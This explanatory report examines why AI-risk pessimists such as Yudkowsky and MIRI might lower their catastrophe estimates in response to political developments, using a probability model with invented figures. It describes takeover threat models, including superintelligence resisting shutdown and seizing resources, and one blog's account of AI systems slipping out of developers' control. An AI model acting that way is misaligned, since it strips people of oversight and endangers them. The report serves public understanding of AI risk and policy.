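# Non-technical reasons AI pessimists gave for lowering their estimates of catastrophe

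## What are these estimates of, and how can politics change them?

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) think a sufficiently advanced system would probably kill everyone. Several of them have named developments outside AI research that could make them less worried: an enforced international halt to AI development, a programme to make humans more intelligent, and a saner response from the public and governments than they had expected. The best known of these researchers are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In 2025 they published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

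A person's catastrophe estimate, or p(doom), is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control. In this report, a pessimist is a researcher or writer whose estimate is about one half or higher. Pessimists worry about superintelligence (often called ASI, for artificial superintelligence), which is AI that substantially surpasses humans at every kind of mental work. Nobody has built such a system yet. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

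Almost all of these estimates are judgements. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* distinguishes them from the chance that a bridge will fail, though people write both as percentages. An engineer can check the figure for a bridge against other bridges, but there are no past superintelligences to count.

### Why the pessimists expect superintelligence to be lethal

The argument starts from how engineers make modern AI. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, knew what their code did. Today, Soares explained in Bateman and Soares's podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), engineers collect huge amounts of data and computing power and run a procedure that tunes the numbers inside the system to fit the data. They understand the procedure but not what comes out of it, so Soares says they grow the system rather than craft it. Training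 can select for good behaviour, but quite different inner goals could produce the same behaviour while the system is weak. He compares this to human evolution, which left people with a taste for sugar and fat that kept them healthy until they could make Oreos. Someone watching early humans eat well could not have told whether they were driven by health or by sweetness. Similarly, he argued in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a chatbot's helpfulness is little evidence of what a far more capable successor would pursue.

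An AI system could kill people without having hostile goals. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, argues that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better with more resources, and worse if humans switch it off or change the goal. Humans are then both an obstacle and a competitor for matter and energy. Soares compares such a system to the builders of a skyscraper, who destroy an ants' nest without bearing the ants any malice. MIRI's researchers suggest that humans would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, which they picture as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed.

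Engineers normally deal with faults by testing, failing and trying again. The pessimists think this stops working once a system can take over, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. In the discussion of *The Problem* on the web forum LessWrong, a defender of the case compared this with raising a dragon in a city. What the keepers learn from the harmless baby has to work the first time on an adult that can defeat the army, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. A less pessimistic commenter replied that a difference between two situations does not show that the lessons will fail to carry over, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. One participant estimated that a three-year window with near-human AI would make a takeover look about three times less likely. MIRI concludes that aligning superintelligence could easily take several generations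 of researchers.

### Conditional and unconditional estimates

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and quotes its thesis that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The thesis has two conditions, that somebody builds superintelligence and that the builders know roughly as little as they do now. Because the thesis is conditional, political news doesn't change it, and Yudkowsky and Soares could still hold it if every government signed and enforced a ban tomorrow.

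Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be read like the remark that we will die if our bus goes over that cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but common sense is to stop the bus before arguing about the exact odds. He said that what optimism he has comes from the title's first word, "if", because people do not have to build it.

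A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence with roughly today's understanding. An unconditional estimate is the overall probability, taking into account the chance that nobody builds it. Yudkowsky gave an unconditional estimate when he told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, though Kraus thinks this may be an overestimate. Soares also gave one in RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), where he called it a good bet that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school.

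MIRI's best-known figure is of neither type. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". Because the figure assumes no such response, an aggressive response would make it inapplicable rather than lower it. Quoting the 90% as MIRI's overall estimate leaves out the policy condition, which matters most here.

Yudkowsky dislikes people trading p(doom) figures. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of the world, and that a useful number would depend on what action people take. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. Some of the forum's readers found that question no clearer, and asked whose policy he meant and with what probability it had to prevent extinction. The person who reposted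 the thread asked that people at least separate the risk from building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered.

### A simple model

The two kinds of estimate fit together in one line. Let d be the conditional estimate, and let q be the probability that people prevent the building of superintelligence until they can do it safely. The unconditional estimate P is then

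P = (1 − q) × d

that is, the chance that prevention fails times the chance that its failure is fatal. Politics works mainly on q and alignment research mainly on d.

Suppose a pessimist has d = 0.95, a moderate has d = 0.20, and both put q, the chance of prevention, at 0.02. Both then raise q to 0.30 in response to political news.

| Invented case | d | P when q = 0.02 | P when q = 0.30 | Fall in P |
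|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.14 | 0.056 |

Any rise in q lowers P by that rise multiplied by d. The same news therefore takes nearly five times as many percentage points off the pessimist's total as off the optimist's, and by that measure good political news should move a pessimist most. Both totals fall by two sevenths, but the pessimist's starts higher. For technical progress alone to lower the pessimist's total as much, with q still at 0.02, d would have to fall from 0.95 to 0.68. The news still doesn't make the pessimist an optimist, because with d at 0.95, q has to reach about 0.47 before the total falls to one half.

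Which events raise q depends on what would prevent superintelligence. The pessimists want a halt, meaning an enforced, open-ended stop to work towards superintelligence in every country able to do it. A pause, in which one or more developers stop for a limited time or on limited work, is weaker. Pacing, which slows frontier development so that safety work can keep up, is weaker still. MIRI thinks a cautious company that stops alone achieves little, because incautious ones carry on, and that American oversight copied by a few close allies would not be enough either. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that MIRI considers the plausible gains in company responsibility, regulation and scholarship to be orders of magnitude too weak. A transparency law that encourages a moderate may therefore not change a MIRI researcher's estimate of q at all.

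Even a halt is only part of q, because governments have to agree on one in time, the agreement has to hold, and somebody has to find a safe way to end the halt.

- Agreement in time is partly a matter of the Overton window, the range of policies that people can discuss in public without seeming absurd. It is also a matter of an unknown deadline, because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies.
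- Whether the halt holds depends on verification, the means by which the parties check that the others comply.
- The way out could be a solution to alignment. Some pessimists would look first to human intelligence augmentation, which means raising human mental ability by genetic methods, brain interfaces or the like, so that abler people could do the alignment work.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of agreement in time is 0.5, the chance that an agreed halt holds is 0.6, and the chance of a safe way out of a halt that holds is 0.5. Their product, q, is 0.15, so a pessimist with d = 0.95 would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.81. If governments then signed an agreement, the chance of agreement would become 1 and q would rise to 0.30, but the pessimist's estimate would fall only to 0.67.

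MIRI's most urgent request is that governments build an off switch, meaning the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt later, which is less than a treaty. An off switch raises the chance that a halt comes in time and holds, but it doesn't stop anything by itself. MIRI grants that it can prevent extinction only if it reaches far enough and somebody uses it soon enough.

### Where the model misleads

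Multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to produce a small number whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and he and his colleagues object to it when optimists split the argument for catastrophe into many steps. The same objection applies to q. Governments frightened enough to sign a halt would probably be frightened enough to police it, so anyone who imagines the treaty signed should also raise the chance that it holds. But a treaty is less likely to hold the longer it has to last. A 0.6 chance of holding for 25 years amounts to a 2% chance of collapse each year, and at that rate the chance of lasting 50 years is only 0.36. Someone who thinks alignment needs generations of work has to consider the longer period, although the extra years also give researchers more time to find a solution.

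The quantities d and q are not independent either. A warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable AI accident or attack, can raise q by alarming governments and raise d by exposing drives that nobody intended. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) describes both effects. After a series of incidents in which AI systems slipped out of their developers' control, the blogger grew more hopeful that people would catch a rogue system, because companies and officials were visibly reacting. Similar misbehaviour also weakened the blogger's belief that greater intelligence brings better morals. The blogger's total estimate rose, mostly because of a decision to give less weight to other people's forecasts.

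The formula also has no term for the dangers of a halt. Astral Codex Ten lists possible risks from delaying too hard among the moderates' reasons for caution, and some readers discussing Yudkowsky's thread wanted any AI policy judged by its effect on every threat to human survival, including those unrelated to AI. If r is the probability of catastrophe when the halt succeeds, the formula becomes P = (1 − q) × d + q × r, and each gain in q lowers P by that gain times the difference between d and r. With r at 0.05 (invented, like the other numbers), the pessimist's estimate falls by 0.25 instead of 0.27, and the moderate's by 0.042 instead of 0.056. For someone whose d is also 0.05, a halt would not lower P at all. Much of the disagreement over a halt could therefore persist between people who agree entirely about politics.

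One of the same readers argued that superintelligence will not come from today's techniques, so d, which is conditional on present methods, could drastically overstate the danger of the methods people will really use. The model covers only building with roughly present understanding and waiting until it is safe to build. A delay that ended early, with alignment half understood, would fall between the two and would still help by lowering d.

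Raising q from 0.02 to 0.30 would also take a great deal of good news, since the odds would have to improve 21-fold. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an online reference page, Yudkowsky places humanity on the bad end of a logistic success curve, an S-shaped curve on which the same improvement does little near the bottom and much in the middle. On this view, the response to the problem is inadequate in several ways, so fixing one of them changes little. A q of 0.02 means odds of 1 to 49. News that tripled those odds would raise q to just under 0.06 and lower the pessimist's total from 0.93 to 0.90, whereas the same tripling from a q of 0.30 would lower the total from 0.67 to 0.42. A pessimist who hardly moves after one piece of good political news may therefore be consistent.

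Stated estimates also differ in their deadlines, and often in what they count as catastrophe. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere as putting the existential threat above 50% with no deadline. The figures may differ because of the deadline, because the higher one covers more than extinction, or because he changed his mind. In a 2026 survey, superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity at a median of 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. Deadlines matter especially when judging the effect of a halt to AI development. A halt that lasted from 2030 to 2060 would remove almost all the risk from an estimate for 2050, but might not change an estimate with no deadline.

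## What did Yudkowsky expect of the public, and what did he say in 2023?

For years before 2023, Yudkowsky expected no useful reaction from the public or governments. He thought people would not recognise the danger in time, and that if they did become alarmed, they would probably make things worse. His 2023 remarks sound hopeful only in comparison with these earlier expectations.

### What he expected before 2023

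In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote an essay arguing that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI roughly as capable as people at most mental work. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to work on a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back for fear of looking foolish in front of others, and that a fire alarm gets them moving because each person knows everyone else has heard it too.

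He thought no event would do the same for AGI, because experts often can't see a breakthrough coming even when they are about to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less, so every sign of approaching AGI would stay open to dispute. Yudkowsky predicted that heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles against worrying about extinction when only the last piece was missing. If the public did panic, he expected it to happen by coincidence, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and over relatively trivial dangers.

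He added what he calls the law of continued failure. If a country lets people use a nine-digit number as the password to all their bank accounts, Yudkowsky argued, it will not fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million passwords, because a country able to learn from the theft would have avoided the mistake in the first place. He expected the authorities who had ignored AGI when it was thirty years away to keep saying silly things when it was five years away. But he wrote that more respected scientists might speak out and that this might change matters, though he could not see how.

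By September 2021 he was gloomier. In an online discussion with anonymous participants, he called the gameboard "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. When a participant asked whether the main obstacle was technical or social, he said it was technical, because even several major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI between three months and two years later unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The participant objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that halted progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but that "Earth was never going to go down that route". He called the problem technical because he gave a halt practically no chance, which in the model above means treating q as a constant close to zero.

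Another participant asked about deliberately making the public afraid of AI research. Yudkowsky doubted that a delay of three months, or even two years, was worth much if everyone still died afterwards. A participant replied that public hostility to the genetic manipulation of humans had presumably slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky did not count this as a success, because he thought the hostility had ruled out even good uses and driven the research into other countries. With AI, he expected officials to turn the fear into an argument for building AGI before some less trustworthy country did. Before the discussion appeared, Yudkowsky added a note crediting the researcher Andrew Critch with the caution that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible will not try it.

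Yudkowsky was just as doubtful about ordinary politics. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* quotes him as writing that no act powerful enough to prevent the world's destruction was inside the Overton window of politics.

In a post on 1 April 2022, he proposed that people give up on survival, which he called unattainable, and try to help humanity "die with dignity". According to a clarification that he and Soares endorsed, only the title and one closing answer were an April Fools' joke. He measured dignity in the log odds of survival, so any project that doubles humanity's odds earns one unit, however poor the odds were. Doubling them, he wrote, would take the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". Such low odds are at the bottom of his logistic success curve, where even a real improvement barely changes the estimate.

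He wrote in the same post that people do not suddenly become more reasonable when they are scared, and that in the end nobody would listen to those who understood the problem. Even if the leading companies, DeepMind and Anthropic, listened and held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers he published that June, is slightly less bleak about the science. He wrote that none of the difficulties on it would be impossible for human scientists with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expected them to have neither.

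### The argument over warning shots

Many people who shared these worries hoped that an early, survivable accident would make governments take the danger seriously. Soares argued against this in October 2022 in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, using the Covid-19 pandemic as his test case. Early in 2021 he had urged effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, to work on getting governments to respond sensibly to biological risk, as practice for AI. In gain-of-function research, scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares thought that if effective altruists could not get countries to ban this research after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, they would not get countries to coordinate on AI.

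Soares thought the virus research was a much easier case than AI. Governments often fund the laboratories, and he thought the research had little support beyond half a dozen researchers who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial backing, and the case for expecting catastrophe from it is more abstract. Yet by late 2022 the world was nowhere near banning the virus research, and the American government was still funding it. Soares had some sympathy with the reply that sane advisers would be more senior by the time AI became dangerous, but he thought anyone relying on it had to explain why sensible people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

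Several readers thought he was drawing too much from one case. On LessWrong, where Soares posts as So8res, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave what he called the only viable counterargument he had heard. Governments are big and varied enough to fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, so perhaps a 10% hope of sane behaviour on AI was still reasonable. Readers offered examples of competence:

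- governments' preparations for the Y2K computer bug;
- the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons;
- the tracking of asteroids;
- the slow spread of nuclear weapons, which countries want far more than anyone wants gain-of-function research.

The nuclear example is the strongest of these because it involves a technology that states badly want. A commenter replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both had the motive and the leverage to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Another recalled the philosopher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. One of Soares's defenders quoted Yudkowsky's version of the point, which was that nuclear bombs did not produce streams of gold and then ignite the atmosphere when someone turned up the flow past an unknown threshold. Yudkowsky wrote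 that he would have been more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if making it more powerful brought no more wealth.

Commenters also disputed the evidence from Covid. One who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic came away thinking that influencing government was easy and neglected. Others asked Soares which campaigns he meant by "valiant effort", since he hadn't listed any. Another, who had looked into why Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, blamed a lack of grassroots support. If few people pushed hard, the failure is weaker evidence of what governments can do under pressure.

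The alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah objected that they had never placed their hopes mainly in governments. They hoped a warning shot would persuade AI companies to take the risk seriously and adopt alignment techniques. Two other commenters, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, estimated how much a warning shot would help. Larsen put the chance of one below 10%, the chance that people would then shift resources to safety at about 80%, and the chance that this would be enough at about 70%, for a total of less than 5.6%. Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75%, the chance of having a good plan ready at 50%, the chance of having the influence to carry it out at 35%, and the chance that the plan would turn a doomed future into a good one at 5%. His total was 0.66%, which he considered a large effect on AI risk. Larsen and Lifland disagreed most about whether a strong reaction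 would solve the problem, which depends largely on how hard alignment is.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more optimistic than Yudkowsky overall, but he also had little trust in the public response. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, he agreed that there might be no fire alarm, and that the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone accepted the danger. But he disagreed with Yudkowsky that somebody had to perform one decisive act to stop everyone else from building a lethal system. He thought aligned AI systems could reduce the risk gradually, partly by convincingly demonstrating the dangers of unaligned ones, so even a mediocre response from society would be worth something.

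Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disagreed with the pessimists more directly on politics. In December 2022 she argued that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without giving it much thought. She pointed out that societies often forgo valuable technologies. One of her examples was the genetic manipulation of humans, which countries had barely pursued even though no treaty bound them all. Yudkowsky had used the same example to show that public fear is blunt and uncontrollable, but blunt fear may be enough for someone who only wants a technology to stop.

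### What he said in 2023

Yudkowsky's first widely heard appearance of 2023 was in February on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. The *Full Transcript* opens with a clip of him saying he can hear "the last winds start to blow". He said the product under discussion could not end the world, but some of the money that investors were "blindly and helplessly" piling into AI would probably accomplish something. In that remark he presented investors as driving events and did not mention voters or governments.

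In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too short. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs.

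The TIME essay also has the passage people most often cite as his change of heart. He wrote that, according to friends, when people outside the AI industry hear about the risk of extinction for the first time, they say "maybe we should not build AGI, then." This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the problem seriously. He concluded that people who talk so sanely deserve to know how bad the situation is, not that governments would act, and he told them that a six-month pause would not fix it. He wrote that he and his partner would tell each other that "a miracle happened" only if governments adopted the whole policy.

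Yudkowsky's hope was based on people's first reactions, which he had heard about from friends. He had tended to expect that frightened people would reason badly, but his friends described people who had only just heard the argument and drew the obvious conclusion from it. These reports are weak evidence about how governments behave when they have money at stake and a rival country to worry about, but they do count against the idea that most people find the argument absurd.

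He was more explicit about the mistake in an interview for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the day after the essay came out. Yudkowsky said he had assumed that a moratorium had no popular support, and that he might have been wrong. Friends kept telling him otherwise, so it seemed foolish to him not even to say what ought to be done. He denied having any cleverer purpose.

At about the same time, the podcaster Lex Fridman released a long interview in which Yudkowsky said he did not expect a massive public outcry pointed in the right direction. If one did come, he would want it to lead to a shutdown of the big clusters of AI chips and a crash programme to make humans more intelligent. When Fridman asked what he would tell young people, he advised them not to expect a long life.

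In a short talk at the TED conference in April, he again asked for an international ban on large training runs, but told the audience that he did not expect it to happen and expected everyone to die. Still, he did not think it was his place to decide for humanity that warning people was pointless. He said he had heard that people outside the technology industry were getting the point faster than people inside it, and that perhaps humanity would wake up one morning and decide to live.

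He put no figure on the change, either in TIME or at TED. That fits the way he had measured progress a year earlier, since a hopeful development could multiply a very small chance of survival several times over and barely change his estimate of catastrophe. These remarks therefore don't show that his estimate fell.

MIRI gave its own account later, in a January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than the staff expected, and that their responses were "pretty reasonable". He gave the reception of the Bankless interview and the TIME essay as examples. He also wrote that Yudkowsky mentions in the essay that "we'd been surprised" by how reasonably non-specialists first react. But the essay describes only Yudkowsky's own reaction to stories from friends, and he calls the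 hope they gave him "tiny".

The update is slightly more positive than anything Yudkowsky said that spring, though Bourgon gave no probability either. According to MIRI, the situation looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year before because the public conversation had shifted. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, which made them more worried that a lethal system might need few further advances, and their hope of a technical solution in time had declined. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan the staff knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research. An organisation can make that change without becoming more optimistic if its hopes for the alternatives fall far enough.

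### How people reacted

MIRI reports that the TIME essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week. A reporter raised it at a White House press briefing, where the response reminded some sympathisers of *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film in which officials laugh off an approaching comet. Jeff Bezos began following Yudkowsky on Twitter. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that things were going at least a bit better than Yudkowsky had thought a month earlier, and MIRI's Rob Bensinger agreed.

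Much of the loudest comment was hostile. Yudkowsky had written that governments enforcing a ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Critics called this incitement to violence, and some wrongly claimed that he wanted a nuclear first strike. Several forum readers who shared his fears thought he had alienated people the cause needed. To test this, another reader sent the essay to four thoughtful friends with no connection to the movement. The first could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but favoured slowing down drastically, since experts took the danger seriously. The second also wanted safeguards, and found the essay overwrought. Two reactions are weak evidence, but they resemble the ones that had briefly given Yudkowsky hope. In a poll from the same weeks, 46% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could end human life on Earth,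 as did 60% of adults under thirty.

Then Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much of the work behind modern AI, also warned publicly that it might escape human control. Hinton thought AI smarter than people might be only five to twenty years away. At the end of May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

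The statement went against part of what Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017. He had expected the heads of major AI groups to go on deriding such fears, but three of them had now signed a statement of them. He had also expected any general alarm to concern trivial dangers, and this one concerned extinction. But it was not a fire alarm as he had defined it, a signal that makes everyone know that action is due. The three executives kept building AI, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, insisted that most researchers did not share the worry. Some who did share it thought he might be right.

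The alarm also did not follow the kind of accident Soares had been writing about. In October 2022 a commenter on his post cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that by 2028 some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously. Within eight months many of them were taking it more seriously, and the main change in that time was that people could talk to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

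*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* may explain why. Its author had spent years working out how each new AI ability would affect the safety of civilisation, and compares the result to a row of dominoes. The release of ChatGPT only knocked over the first one. By this account, a warning moves people who have already decided what it would mean, and several earlier warnings failed because even the experts couldn't agree on what was happening. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a useful warning must come early enough, make a vivid impression, happen suddenly and be unexpected. ChatGPT was sudden and vivid, and few in the public expected it. It is less clear what would surprise a public now used to such systems.

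### Had the pessimists misjudged society?

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the AI trends institute Epoch, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that many stories of AI catastrophe rested on a false assumption, that of an inattentive humanity. In one such story from 2022, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, another system tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets each incident as fast as an oil spill. The social scientist Stefan Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills, and that harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them more. Barnett thought events had confirmed Schubert's view, pointing to the pause letter, the extinction statement, hearings in Congress, and the first government measures that autumn. All this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless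 and had tiny economic effects, so he expected the response to get stricter as the systems became more powerful.

Barnett traced the assumption of an inattentive public partly to Yudkowsky's old picture of how AGI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had described "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team whose program suddenly learns to improve itself. He expected the leap to take weeks or hours rather than years, so the public would see nothing alarming until it was too late. A commenter objected that the debate had been about whether one or two insights could produce a sudden leap, and that Yudkowsky had not been predicting how many people would be working on AI beforehand. That may be a fair reading, but the picture still made it easy to assume the public would be inattentive. By 2023, hundreds of millions of people had seen or heard of the AI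 being developed.

Barnett thought substantial regulation was likely whatever activists did. He put the chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception in the most powerful AI models before 2035 at between 60% and 90%. Regulators might require companies to test a model in a simulated world, or to have a second model check it for lies. He worried more about clumsy laws, like the one Congress passed in 1998 that made it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people whose copying was otherwise lawful. He therefore wanted his readers to put less effort into raising the alarm and more into getting the details of regulation right.

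Some commenters replied that the response so far was shallow. One called the declaration from that month's international summit in Britain vague and full of applause lines. Another passed on an attendee's remark that the summit had hardly discussed AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps. A third found the recent moves slightly encouraging because they made it a little more likely that governments would eventually halt AI development, but said that little short of a halt would reduce his alarm much. He suspected that he and Barnett disagreed mainly about how hard alignment is, and Barnett said much the same about his own objections to pause proposals. Someone who expects ordinary regulation to be enough will read 2023 as strong evidence of safety, while a pessimist will see only a slight rise in the chance of a halt, from almost nothing.

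Other readers said that people worried about extinction had worked hard for these policies, and drew the opposite lesson, that advocates should push harder. Barnett's supporters pointed to China, which had regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022 with less influence from such people, and to the European Union's AI Act, whose drafting began before the risk of extinction was widely recognized. One supporter granted that advocates had some influence on the American executive order that October. He also noted that the Chinese standard for testing models did not focus on catastrophic risks. Governments seem willing to regulate AI without prompting, but they were not regulating it against the danger the pessimists had in mind.

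The response could also fade. A writer on the same forum had warned of this in the summer of 2023, soon after the extinction statement. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, he wrote, then by 2028 people would have seen plenty of benefits and some ordinary harms, and the scare of 2023 would look as silly as *Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that many remember as a false prophecy of collapse. The real danger would then arrive just when the politicians who had staked their reputations on it were most embarrassed. He advised his readers to say openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and not to assume that they had won the argument for good.

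Several readers thought he was too worried. They said that AI would keep doing impressive and unsettling things, and that a decade is a short time to wait for a prediction of this size. Another reader doubted that impressive AI would help. He argued that people who use a product every day without harm will conclude that it is safe, and that opposition over lost jobs or misinformation may do little to make the most powerful systems safer.

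## Why did MIRI move from alignment research to policy?

For most of MIRI's history, its staff tried to work out how people could build superintelligence safely. They had begun to lose faith in this research before 2023, and the public's alarm that year mainly gave them something else to try. By early 2024, their first priority was persuading governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

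### The research that failed

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such a system safe, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, its staff mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in threats to human survival. In 2013 they took up agent foundations, theoretical work on what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, and in 2017 they began several engineering projects.

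In the 2017 projects, MIRI's researchers looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that tunes the numbers inside a modern AI system. They wanted a foundation that would let people follow a system's internal reasoning. They kept most of the work private because they feared it could speed up progress towards superintelligence.

In December 2020 Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that this work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed, but progress was too slow for the time he thought was left. The failure didn't make MIRI's leaders think better of other people's alignment proposals. Some researchers left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI considered housing many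 approaches, committing to a single new one, or carrying the old theories forward in another form, all of which were still research plans.

In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI employee described an ambitious research push of 2020 and 2021 as "absolutely the right bet", although it produced essentially nothing. The employee considered the agent foundations work a clear success because researchers elsewhere had taken up many of its ideas.

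MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and publishing its views, including Yudkowsky's grim 2021 discussions. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, which MIRI (2025) attributes to scaling back. By the end of 2022 it had a smaller research programme and no new plan that its leaders believed in.

### The January 2024 update

In October 2023 Malo Bourgon became chief executive and Soares moved from that post to president. Bourgon came from the administrative side of MIRI. According to Clearer Thinking, he had been a programme management analyst and then chief operating officer. His strategy update of January 2024 set out three objectives:

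1. Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.
2. Communications: explain the danger candidly to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first objective.
3. Research: continue some alignment work, along with research that helps the other two.

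Bourgon expected the first two to take priority over the third because time was short. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast put AGI nine years away, and MIRI thinks aligning superintelligence could easily take generations. It wrote that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time unless policy gave the field more years.

Bourgon attributed the change to three developments of 2023. The abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of the staff more worried, while the public's receptiveness and warnings from leading AI scientists had made MIRI more hopeful. As an example, he described one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of bipartisan meetings in the United States Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking those present for their p(doom), while senators and their staff took notes. MIRI would not have predicted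 such interest at the start of the year, though asking for a probability did not commit any senator to act.

Bourgon also argued that policy work could be useful even if nobody agreed to a halt soon, because it would set precedents to build on if a major but survivable AI disaster later alarmed governments. MIRI was now planning for such warning shots, though fifteen months earlier its president, Soares, had argued that they probably wouldn't change much. The two positions are compatible, since Bourgon claimed only that preparation would help.

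### Two opposite changes of mind

Harlan Stewart, who had just joined the communications team, wrote in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter that MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. Bourgon had explained that until recently MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution, even though researchers had made little progress on one, because such an agreement would obviously be difficult to reach.

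A change of strategy is weak evidence of a lower catastrophe estimate, because the best option can change even as every option looks worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 2022 a pessimist put d, the conditional estimate, at 0.95 and q, the chance of prevention, at 0.01, for a total of 0.94. During 2023 this person loses more faith in alignment research and raises d to 0.98, but also sees the public's reaction and raises q to 0.03. Tripling the chance of prevention is a good reason to leave research for policy, but the total still rises to 0.95. The total would have fallen only if q had passed 0.04.

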